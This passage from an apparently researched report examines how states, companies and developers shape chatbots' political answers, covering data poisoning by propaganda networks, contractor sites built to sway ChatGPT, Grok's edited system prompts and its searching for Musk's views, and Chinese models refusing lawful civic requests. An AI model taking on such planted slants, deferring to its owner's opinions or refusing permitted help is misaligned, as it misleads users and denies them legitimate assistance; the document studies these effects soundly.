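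Their stronger argument is that the harm occurs only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot then accepts what it finds. But users may not ask such questions by chance. All 15 narratives in NPR's test had also spread on social media, where people could see a false story and then ask a chatbot whether it was true. The false pages would then influence the people who had tried to check. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

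### State media as the only source

The audits study search results as users find them, so the researchers don't control which pages a chatbot reads. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues controlled what the models read by using their own collection of state media articles. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. For example, they asked about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

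In one version of the experiment, the models could read only articles from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian brought up Russian outlets and one in Ukrainian brought up Ukrainian outlets. In another, they could read state media articles from every country that claimed the territory. Li and colleagues ran both versions with articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreign readers, and with articles in other languages, which they mostly write for their own citizens.

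When models read a country's state media, their answers about disputed territories moved toward that country's claims, and English articles had the strongest effect. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's agreement with Wikipedia differed between the language of the country that controls a territory and the languages of the other claimants. When the models read English articles from a single country, this relative difference exceeded 100 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and Cohere's Command-R.

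A chatbot asked a question in Arabic could therefore give a more slanted answer after reading a government's English articles than after reading its Arabic ones. The English articles may be more one-sided, or the models may adopt claims more readily from English text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is even partly right, a government that wants to influence chatbots abroad would gain by publishing in English, as Russian state outlets already do far more than Ukrainian ones.

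Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as their standard of accuracy. They suggest that many opposing arguments in the input may move a model away from the answer it would otherwise have given. Giving a chatbot both sides' official media can make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate by this standard. Unsurprisingly, searching Wikipedia itself raised the models' agreement with it in seven of eight settings.

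The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so all four are old by current standards. The experiment also left out private news outlets, which real search results usually include. It comes closest to real conditions in languages such as Turkmen, where one government's outlets publish much of the news a search engine can find.

### Companies that want chatbots to cite them

Businesses have a commercial reason to influence the same search results. Users who get an answer from an AI system rarely visit the sites it came from. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 percent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source in it, while 15 percent of users who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. A company that relied on visits to its site may now need the AI system's answer to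 mention its product.

Generative engine optimization is the practice of changing web pages to make them more visible in AI answers. Researchers have tested rewriting a page's text, changing its structure, and using more openly manipulative methods. A political organization could use any of these as easily as a business could. They are also cheaper than running a network of 150 sites, because a page only needs to match the right queries better than competing pages do.

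Companies that rank well in ordinary search can't count on the same prominence in AI answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* collected AI engines' answers over time and replayed their searches to see which pages they retrieved. The engines mostly cited pages from the top of their own rankings, and those rankings almost never contained the pages that Google or Bing returned for the same searches. This was true even of Google's Gemini. What a model had learned in training also affected which brands appeared, and visibility changed from week to week in ways that publishers could not observe.

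This makes optimization harder to do reliably, but doesn't protect users from it. A publisher can still try many versions of a page and keep the ones that engines cite. A newspaper that no longer appears in the answers may have no way to find out why.

### Who controls the search index

A search system can only rank pages in its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. Few companies maintain an index of most of the web, because doing so requires crawling and revisiting billions of pages. Google and Microsoft each run a large index and also sell AI systems that use web search. If one index drops a site, the site can disappear from the search results of every chatbot that depends on that index, even if other developers never decided to exclude it.

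The finding that AI engines rank pages differently from Google and Bing shows that developers have a good deal of control over the final selection of pages, whoever collected them. The engines may still lack independent indexes, because a developer can rent access to another company's index and reorder the results.

That selection heavily favors some sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how evenly four AI search engines spread their citations across websites in 2,848 answers to 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. The citations had a Gini index of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means every site receives the same number of citations and values near 1 mean a single site receives nearly all of them. Ordinary search results are also concentrated, and the figure doesn't show whether AI search is more so.

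FDD wants AI companies to give state-controlled media less weight in their chatbots' answers. A search system that did this would still need other sources, and many leading newspapers are behind paywalls or closed to AI crawlers.

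## Developers and governments that choose a model's data and instructions

A developer that gives state media less weight, as FDD proposes, changes its own model's inputs. Governments can influence the same choices by giving developers orders or by refusing to buy models that don't meet their conditions.

### Four methods of direct control

A developer choosing sources for pretraining can give one of them more weight by repeating it. If the source supplies a share s of the text and the developer includes it k times, its new share is

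ks / (1 − s + ks)

A source that supplies 1 percent of the text would supply about 4.8 percent if the developer included it five times.

Many people may write sample conversations and rate answers for post-training, but a few people can write the guidelines they all follow. Someone could also use post-training to give a model a secret loyalty.

Developers can make a model refuse requests by post-training it or by adding separate software that checks questions and answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes refusals that the model generates from error messages and prewritten messages. Error messages and prewritten messages suggest a filter outside the model, which the developer can change without retraining the model. Not every refusal is censorship, since a model may decline because it doesn't recognize the person in the question.

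The system prompt takes the fewest people to change and acts fastest. For a large developer, the four methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | People needed | Time until answers change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and weighting sources | A small data team | Months, until the next model is ready | Very little, since most companies keep their corpora secret |
| Writing post-training examples | A few to write guidelines, often many to follow them | Days to weeks | The new answers, but not the examples |
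| Setting refusals | A few | Minutes with a filter, longer through training | The refusal, but rarely the rule behind it |
| Writing the system prompt | One person with access | Minutes | The new answers, and the prompt if the developer publishes it or the model reveals it |

### Changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known case of someone changing a chatbot's political answers through its system prompt involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early 2025, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI later admitted that a change to the prompt had shielded the two men from this criticism, and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

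Early on 14 May 2025, another change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. Musk had repeatedly promoted claims about the subject.

xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies, according to IT-Online. The company called it unauthorized and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised checks to stop individual employees from doing this again, which suggests that one person had been enough.

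People noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa even in answers to unrelated questions. A prompt that affected only answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

xAI also promised to monitor Grok around the clock and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Published prompts let outsiders check only one of the four methods, however. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other adjustment. When someone asked for openness about such methods too, an xAI engineer replied, "Good point."

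Musk has also changed Grok's answers openly. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk promised to "fix that by morning," and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Grok was given a new prompt in early July 2025, after which users noticed its answers shift to the right.

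xAI could change Grok's political answers quickly, but not precisely. The *New York Times* measured the shift by giving Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a summary by FlowingData (2025).

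The Star reported that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes searched the web for Musk's opinion before giving its own (*Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the chatbot which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, *Grok*, 2025).

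In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned itself with the company. If that is right, Grok needed no instruction to consult Musk's views, only information about who owned it. Within a week of the release, xAI had changed the prompt to stop the searches, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

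### Grokipedia

In late 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. xAI copied articles from Wikipedia and uses its chatbot, Grok, to expand them and write new ones. Users can suggest corrections, which Grok reviews. xAI therefore controls both a chatbot and a reference work that other companies' chatbots can read.

Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, though far less than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the search marketing company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70. Nobody has measured whether those citations carry xAI's views into other chatbots' answers.

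The influence may be greatest on obscure subjects. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, acknowledges that the AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. For a little-known person or company, a Grokipedia article could be the most detailed page a search finds, even if it contains mistakes. Grokipedia's text could also enter other developers' training data, and xAI's decisions about Grok would then affect their models too.

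An encyclopedia that depends on one company can also stop being updated without notice. Masnick and Moody cite an investigation by the website Lawfare, which found that Grokipedia, with 5.9 million pages, had almost stopped processing corrections in April 2026. Even the article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not mention its stock market launch, although users had been submitting it since June. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok has since started reviewing articles again.

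### China's rules for generative AI

While Musk can rewrite the instructions of one company's chatbot, the Chinese government sets conditions for every public chatbot in the country. It does so under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's rules for generative AI as an extension of the country's internet censorship. Article 4 of the rules requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values." It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability.

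The rules also require companies to ensure that their training data is lawful, and to prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining their models. Because Chinese law forbids much political speech, the requirement to use lawful data probably keeps some political text out of training data, as well as pirated and private text.

In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they open to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leaves censorship to the companies and can fine them or shut them down if they do it badly. Its inspectors have tested how models answer politically sensitive questions.

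A campaign between April and July 2025 shows how the regulator can affect both data and refusals. The regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling, and that other companies had improved their filters. A small number of officials can influence many models this way, because the companies' own engineers choose the sources and write the filters.

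### What Chinese models refuse to do

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were badly wrong. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for calling for political reform, as a Japanese scientist. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 percent for two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, and 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Censorship can also affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly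 because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Censored Chinese training text probably doesn't explain most of the refusals. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank for 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules, refused least. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less strict.

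*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of a political request at a time, because refusal rates alone don't show which political activities the developers want to restrict. The 216 requests were written as if from an ordinary citizen and covered 18 policy topics, such as pensions and election procedures. Half asked for help organizing other people in a lawful, peaceful activity, such as a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Each request either supported or opposed the government and was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed between settings.

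The study tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The Chinese models refused requests set in China about 62 percentage points more often than the same requests set abroad. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

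The purpose of the request mattered as well. Averaged over the three settings, the Chinese models refused these percentages:

| Request | Research and writing alone | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6 | 53.7 |
| Opposes the government | 41.7 | 65.7 |

Refusals rose by 27.1 points on average when a request involved organizing others, and by 15.0 when it involved opposing the government. Citizens who wanted to organize in support of the government were refused more often than those who wanted to criticize it on their own. For nonpolitical community events, organizing raised refusals by only 8 points, so the models were not just avoiding group activities.

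This resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together to act. A government can learn about corruption and failed policies from criticism, but organized citizens can threaten its rule.

The resemblance is only partial, because the models also refused a great deal of solitary criticism. They were also more restrictive about China than the averages suggest. Half of the requests set in China involved organizing. Even if the models refused all of those, their overall refusal rate of 86.1 percent for China means that they refused at least 72 percent of the requests for solitary research and writing. Organizing therefore raised the refusal rate by at most about 28 points in the Chinese setting, and by an average of at least 27 points in the other two. Liu and colleagues had predicted that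 this effect would be strongest for requests about China. It was at most slightly stronger there, although the models already refused so many of those requests that a stronger effect might not have been visible.

The models could usually distinguish criticism from organizing. When Liu and colleagues had the models classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labeled solitary criticism 95.2 percent of the time, and the fourth refused to classify some requests. Developers who are penalized for allowing too much but not for refusing too much may find it safer to block both criticism and organizing.

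Asking in Chinese made the restrictions harder to see. The effect of organizing was nearly the same as in English, at 29.2 points, but the effect of setting a request in China fell to about 20, partly because 23 percent of the answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Researchers can count posts that disappear from a social network, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, and even that person may not recognize an evasive answer as a refusal.

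Refusals to help people organize are more directly relevant to concentration of power than flattering answers about a government, because citizens usually have to act together to check or remove their rulers. The experiment did not measure whether anyone gave up on a petition after a refusal, and people can still organize without a chatbot.

### Comparing models from different countries

Chinese and American models differ in several ways at once, any of which could affect what they refuse to answer. A Chinese model has to comply with Chinese law, usually learns from more Chinese text, and comes from a company with its own customers and ideas about safety. Pan and Xu therefore say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

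Such comparisons also depend heavily on which models researchers choose. To test whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics, Liu and colleagues gave eight Chinese and American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 comparably harmful nonpolitical ones. The difference between the Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 24 percent gave a result at least that large. The 18.4-point gap also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

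Changing the setting within the same model avoids this problem because the data, developer and legal environment stay the same. This comparison shows that the Chinese models treat requests about China differently, but not whether a law, the training text or a company decision caused the difference. The American models, which don't need Beijing's approval, also refused far more requests about China than about other countries. Their developers may have wanted to protect users from the risks of organizing there, or the models may have learned from their training text that such requests are sensitive.

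For a broader comparison in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Their prompts didn't mention politics. In new conversations, they asked each model how favorable its own descriptions were. The ratings therefore depend on how a model judges text as well as on what it writes.

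The results differed by language and by region. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave higher ratings than other American models to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok did the same for people associated with national sovereignty. Baidu's model was more favorable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba aims more at international customers.

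These differences within countries suggest that companies have considerable freedom under the same laws. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to Grok in this study, which predates the 2025 changes to Grok's prompt. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

A government's restrictions can also spread beyond the companies it regulates. DeepSeek's R1 favors the Chinese government in its English answers too, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship appears in several languages and passes to models that other developers train on R1's output. A filter on a company's servers would not spread this way, so at least some of R1's restrictions probably come from training.

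### Political neutrality in US government purchasing

The United States has no comparable approval process for chatbots, but its government has put political conditions on the models it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma.

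The White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order on 11 December 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must at least ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of how the model works, user guides and a way to report violations. They can also ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

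Agencies have since implemented the rules in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

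The final GSA clause is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. But it allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

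The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. On 20 October it gave its purchasing staff templates for enforcing both truthfulness and neutrality and told them compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Supporters want to protect government users from political views that a developer has built into a model. The White House's AI Action Plan called for models "free from top-down ideological bias," according to ExecutiveGov. Russell Vought, the budget director, presented the rules as a way of "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The changes to Grok partly support this argument by showing that a developer can alter a model's political answers without telling its users. The rules are also fairly limited. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes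 Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires information.

Some critics think the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Others worry that officials could use the rules to impose their own politics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in Will (2026) that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause is much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Buyl and colleagues object more generally that there is no agreed neutral position to enforce. They argue that governments should require openness about developers' choices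 and prevent a few models from dominating.

These objections matter beyond government offices because, as Crowell & Moring notes, the federal government is the world's largest buyer and its conditions can affect how companies design their products. A developer that doesn't want to maintain a separate government version might change the model that everyone uses. Unlike a Chinese developer, it could instead give up the federal contracts and still offer its chatbot to the public. The memo's list of possible disclosures has an item for changes made to comply with foreign governments' rules but none for changes made at the request of American officials.

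## Deliberate and incidental influence

Whoever rewrites a chatbot's system prompt means to change its answers. With training data and search results, the purpose is often less clear. A Chinese official who scripts a newspaper article wants to influence the people who read it. If the article also affects a chatbot's answers, the influence is deliberate as propaganda and incidental as far as the chatbot is concerned. Three questions describe such a case better than a single choice between deliberate and incidental:

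1. Did someone publish or withhold the text to influence what people think or do?
2. Did they want the text to reach AI systems?
3. Did the developer know about the influence and leave it in place?

The table lists the answers to these questions for the main cases. Two of the cases involve websites that contractors publish for the Israeli government. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, has at least 11 such sites. The media company Piro created the Hanover Institute, which looks like an American think tank.

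| Case | Did someone want to influence people? | Did they want AI systems to read the text? | Did developers know and leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted news in China | Yes, mainly readers in China | No sign of it | Researchers published the effect in 2026, and it persists in newer models |
| Pravda network | Yes | Probably | Some did: Copilot still linked to it weeks after NewsGuard's report |
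| Glassbridge | Yes | Probably not | Google had identified it by 2024, but crawlers missed most of its text |
| Clock Tower X's sites | Yes | Yes, by contract | Unclear |
| Hanover Institute | Yes | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| National vaccine schedules | Yes, parents in one country | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Publishers' opt-outs | No | No, they wanted to keep text away from AI | Yes, a crawler has to read an opt-out to obey it |
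| Few web pages in small languages | No | No | Yes, the problem is well known |
| Changes to Grok's prompt | Apparently | Yes | Someone at xAI made them |

### Evidence of intent

Outsiders usually have to infer what a publisher wanted. A piece of evidence helps only if it is more likely to turn up when the publisher is targeting AI systems than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, makes this exact:

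odds after = odds before × P(E | targets AI) / P(E | does not target AI)

Suppose that 90 percent of propaganda sites aimed at AI have a sitemap for crawlers, and that 80 percent of other propaganda sites have one too, because they want Google to list their pages. Finding a sitemap multiplies the odds that a propaganda site is aimed at AI by 0.9 / 0.8, or only about 1.1. A contract to change chatbots' answers is much stronger evidence, because a publisher with no interest in chatbots would be unlikely to sign one.

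Clock Tower X, Parscale's firm, signed a contract promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations," according to Responsible Statecraft. GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT. Parscale registered on 18 September 2025 under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the work was worth $6 million and reached the firm through the advertising group Havas.

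The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* found the same clause in the Justice Department's records. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using the sites to influence search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He said he was correcting false claims and that his filings disclosed the work. Each site also carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it for Israel, but someone who gets the site's argument from a chatbot may never see that notice.

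A contract shows what the client bought, which may be more than the contractor can deliver. This one also covers much besides chatbots, and at least 80 percent of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Later filings can be less informative. In a June 2026 update, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October but described the work only as digital advertising and a campaign against antisemitism, without mentioning the plan for chatbots.

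The Hanover Institute's reports are better evidence of intent than the paperwork. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes an invoice that mentions content for "digital and social media platforms in the United States," which could describe any publicity campaign. But the institute published 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days in August 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026). That is about 62,000 words a day, far more than a human audience would read.

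Wullman (2026) points out in *124 reports in nine days* that almost every headline is a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" Search systems that rank pages by similarity in meaning would tend to favor such a page when a user asks that question. The producers were also watching what chatbots said. For the Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), they asked ChatGPT 20 questions about the conspiracy theory, and it rejected the theory every time.

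The reports are repetitive. Twenty note that no court has issued a final verdict on an accusation against Israel, and the Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with a similar statement. Eighty-eight cite the same study of antisemitic Facebook comments, 454 times in total. Consistent wording may make text easier for a model to learn, but the repetition could also be a by-product of writing the reports with AI.

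Most of the sites that Israel funds have only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). A small audience is weak evidence on its own that the sites are meant to influence AI systems, because propaganda aimed at people often attracts few of them. Clock Tower X's YouTube channel, for example, is clearly aimed at people and also has few viewers.

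### Pravda and Glassbridge

The published evidence that the Pravda network targets AI is circumstantial. The network publishes millions of articles, hardly anyone visits its sites, and the sites are easy to crawl. Each of these facts also fits an attempt to rank well in Google. The network started in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so its original purpose was probably something else.

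The facts are more persuasive together. An operator who wanted human readers would presumably have changed approach after attracting few of them for several years. But the operators may be paid for volume. Alyukov and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. DFRLab's "almost certainly" therefore seems a little too strong, though AI is a likely target by now.

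The audit by Alyukov and colleagues is evidence about how well grooming works, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone is attempting it. They attribute most of the chatbots' links to Pravda pages to data voids, which can bring up a propaganda site whether or not its owner was thinking of chatbots. An operator can also target AI systems and fail.

Crawlers couldn't read Glassbridge's pages, which suggests that its operators weren't targeting training data. Operators trying to influence models that way would probably have checked what crawlers could see. They may have incompetently failed to check, though, and they could switch to readable pages at any time.

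The Israeli campaigns also show that clear intent doesn't guarantee much effect. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite Clock Tower X's sites. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited material from the campaigns. Wullman's Hebrew article *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026) reports that Israeli officials acknowledge spending millions with unimpressive results so far. The best-documented influence on models comes from Chinese state media, whose producers apparently weren't trying to affect the models.

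### What developers knew

A developer can know that propaganda reaches its model without knowing which pages are responsible. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches the web through another company's systems, and that Anthropic reviews cases where Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer. This shows that Anthropic knew about the general problem, but not that it knew about Clock Tower X's sites before a reporter asked.

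Whether an influence counts as deliberate also depends on how easily the developer could have removed it. Blocking a website from search is far easier than retraining a model, so leaving a known propaganda site in search results is closer to a deliberate choice than leaving its traces in a finished model.

Some influence is hard to remove from training data, even before training begins. Waight and colleagues found most of China's official wording outside known government and news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of it in the training data.

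### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues tested whether institutions other than state media influence chatbots. They used the schedules that health ministries publish to tell parents when a child should get each vaccine. The ministries want parents to follow these schedules, but the schedules are not propaganda, and each ministry writes for one country.

Researchers collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each for one dose of one vaccine. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for that dose. The American schedule was the most common answer across all languages, partly because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, the models gave the American age between 51 and 69 percent of the time.

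The researchers then looked only at the 487 recommendations that differ from the American ones. They estimated that GPT-4o would give the country's own recommendation 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8 percent of the time if 98 percent did. A ministry therefore seems to have more influence when a larger share of its language's speakers live in its country, although even at 98 percent the model is wrong about five times out of six. Languages concentrated in one country may also differ in other ways, such as how much medical text they have online.

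The US government presumably did not intend to change when Croatian or Korean children get their vaccines. One of *Nature*'s referees noted that small states could find it harder to get people to follow something as simple as a vaccine schedule if those people ask chatbots instead. The same model can also give parents different vaccination ages in different languages. Waight and colleagues think this could affect trust in vaccines, but they did not test it.

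### What depends on intent

Intent matters for blame. A newspaper that blocks crawlers to protect its income deserves less blame than a contractor who invents a think tank, even if both make a chatbot's sources worse. Wrongly blaming a foreign government also does harm. Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that panic about disinformation lowers trust in reliable media and raises support for repressive policies.

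Some laws also depend on intent. The form that Clock Tower X filed defines political activity as something a person "believes will, or that the person intends to" influence American officials or the public on policy. Parscale's work fits that definition by his own account. An editor in China who prints a scripted article for local readers has no such intention, even if it later changes what a chatbot tells an American.

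Intent matters in practice because deliberate actors adapt. If a developer blocks a propaganda site, its owner can move the text to a new address or get other sites to copy it. Removing repeated pages across crawls would roughly halve the number of state media articles in FineWeb, and publishers who weren't trying to get into the corpus would have no reason to respond. A filter that works well on today's state media might therefore fail against a government that was trying to get past it.

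Intent makes little difference to the user. A parent who gets the wrong age for a vaccine is equally misinformed whether the error came from a propagandist or from the amount of American text online. Researchers can also detect and measure a slant without knowing anyone's motives, as the comparisons between Chinese and English answers show, and a developer can correct the answers without proving what a ministry wanted.

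### Epistemic subordination

In *Epistemic Subordination*, the legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh (2026) describe a harm that doesn't depend on intent. They define epistemic subordination as building a body of knowledge where "one epistemology is the default and every other is a deviation." Here, an epistemology means a community's way of knowing and reasoning.

They argue that models learn from an internet where the languages and assumptions of dominant groups prevail. Training then turns this text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to particular sources, which in their view makes the dominant outlook irreversible. Post-training and system prompts change the model's outputs but not its underlying knowledge.

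A religious school is one example. It can choose the books in its library, but if it uses AI to plan lessons, it also brings in the model's secular Western assumptions. It can't train a replacement model, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require far more text than most minority cultures have.

Abiri and Towfigh think existing law misses this harm even where the law doesn't require intent. In the United States, since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), courts have been able to strike down a job requirement that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer meant no harm. But a plaintiff still has to identify the requirement. With a chatbot, one company may train the model, another may adjust it and a third may offer it to the public, and nobody can point to a single rule that produced the answer. Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law should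 govern how developers build models as well as what the models do.

Abiri and Towfigh's claim that the outlook is irreversible goes too far. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, 6,400 examples of scripted news were enough to change many of Llama 2's answers about China. They could reply that later training often changes only the surface, and Tam's finding that a partisan direction survived post-training partly supports this. But the 6,400 examples were used for additional pretraining, the stage where a model gets most of its knowledge. A community that can't afford to train a model from scratch may still be able to pay for further training of an open-weight model.

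Chatbots tend to favor governments more in the languages of countries with little press freedom, which is also evidence against a single dominant outlook. In Turkmen, much of the available text comes from the government, and the missing views include those of Turkmenistan's own citizens. Adding more Turkmen text from state outlets to a corpus could make this worse. The vaccine study fits Abiri and Towfigh's account better, because the American schedule dominated the answers in other countries' languages.

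In one cited test, the best models scored 80.7 percent in English and 57.0 percent in Yoruba. The gap puts Yoruba speakers at a serious disadvantage, but it could come from the models' poor command of Yoruba, so the test can't show that the models subordinate a Yoruba way of knowing.

### From incidental effect to deliberate use

Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional." They worry that this could change, because evidence that media control affects chatbots alerts governments to the effect and gives them a reason to use it deliberately.

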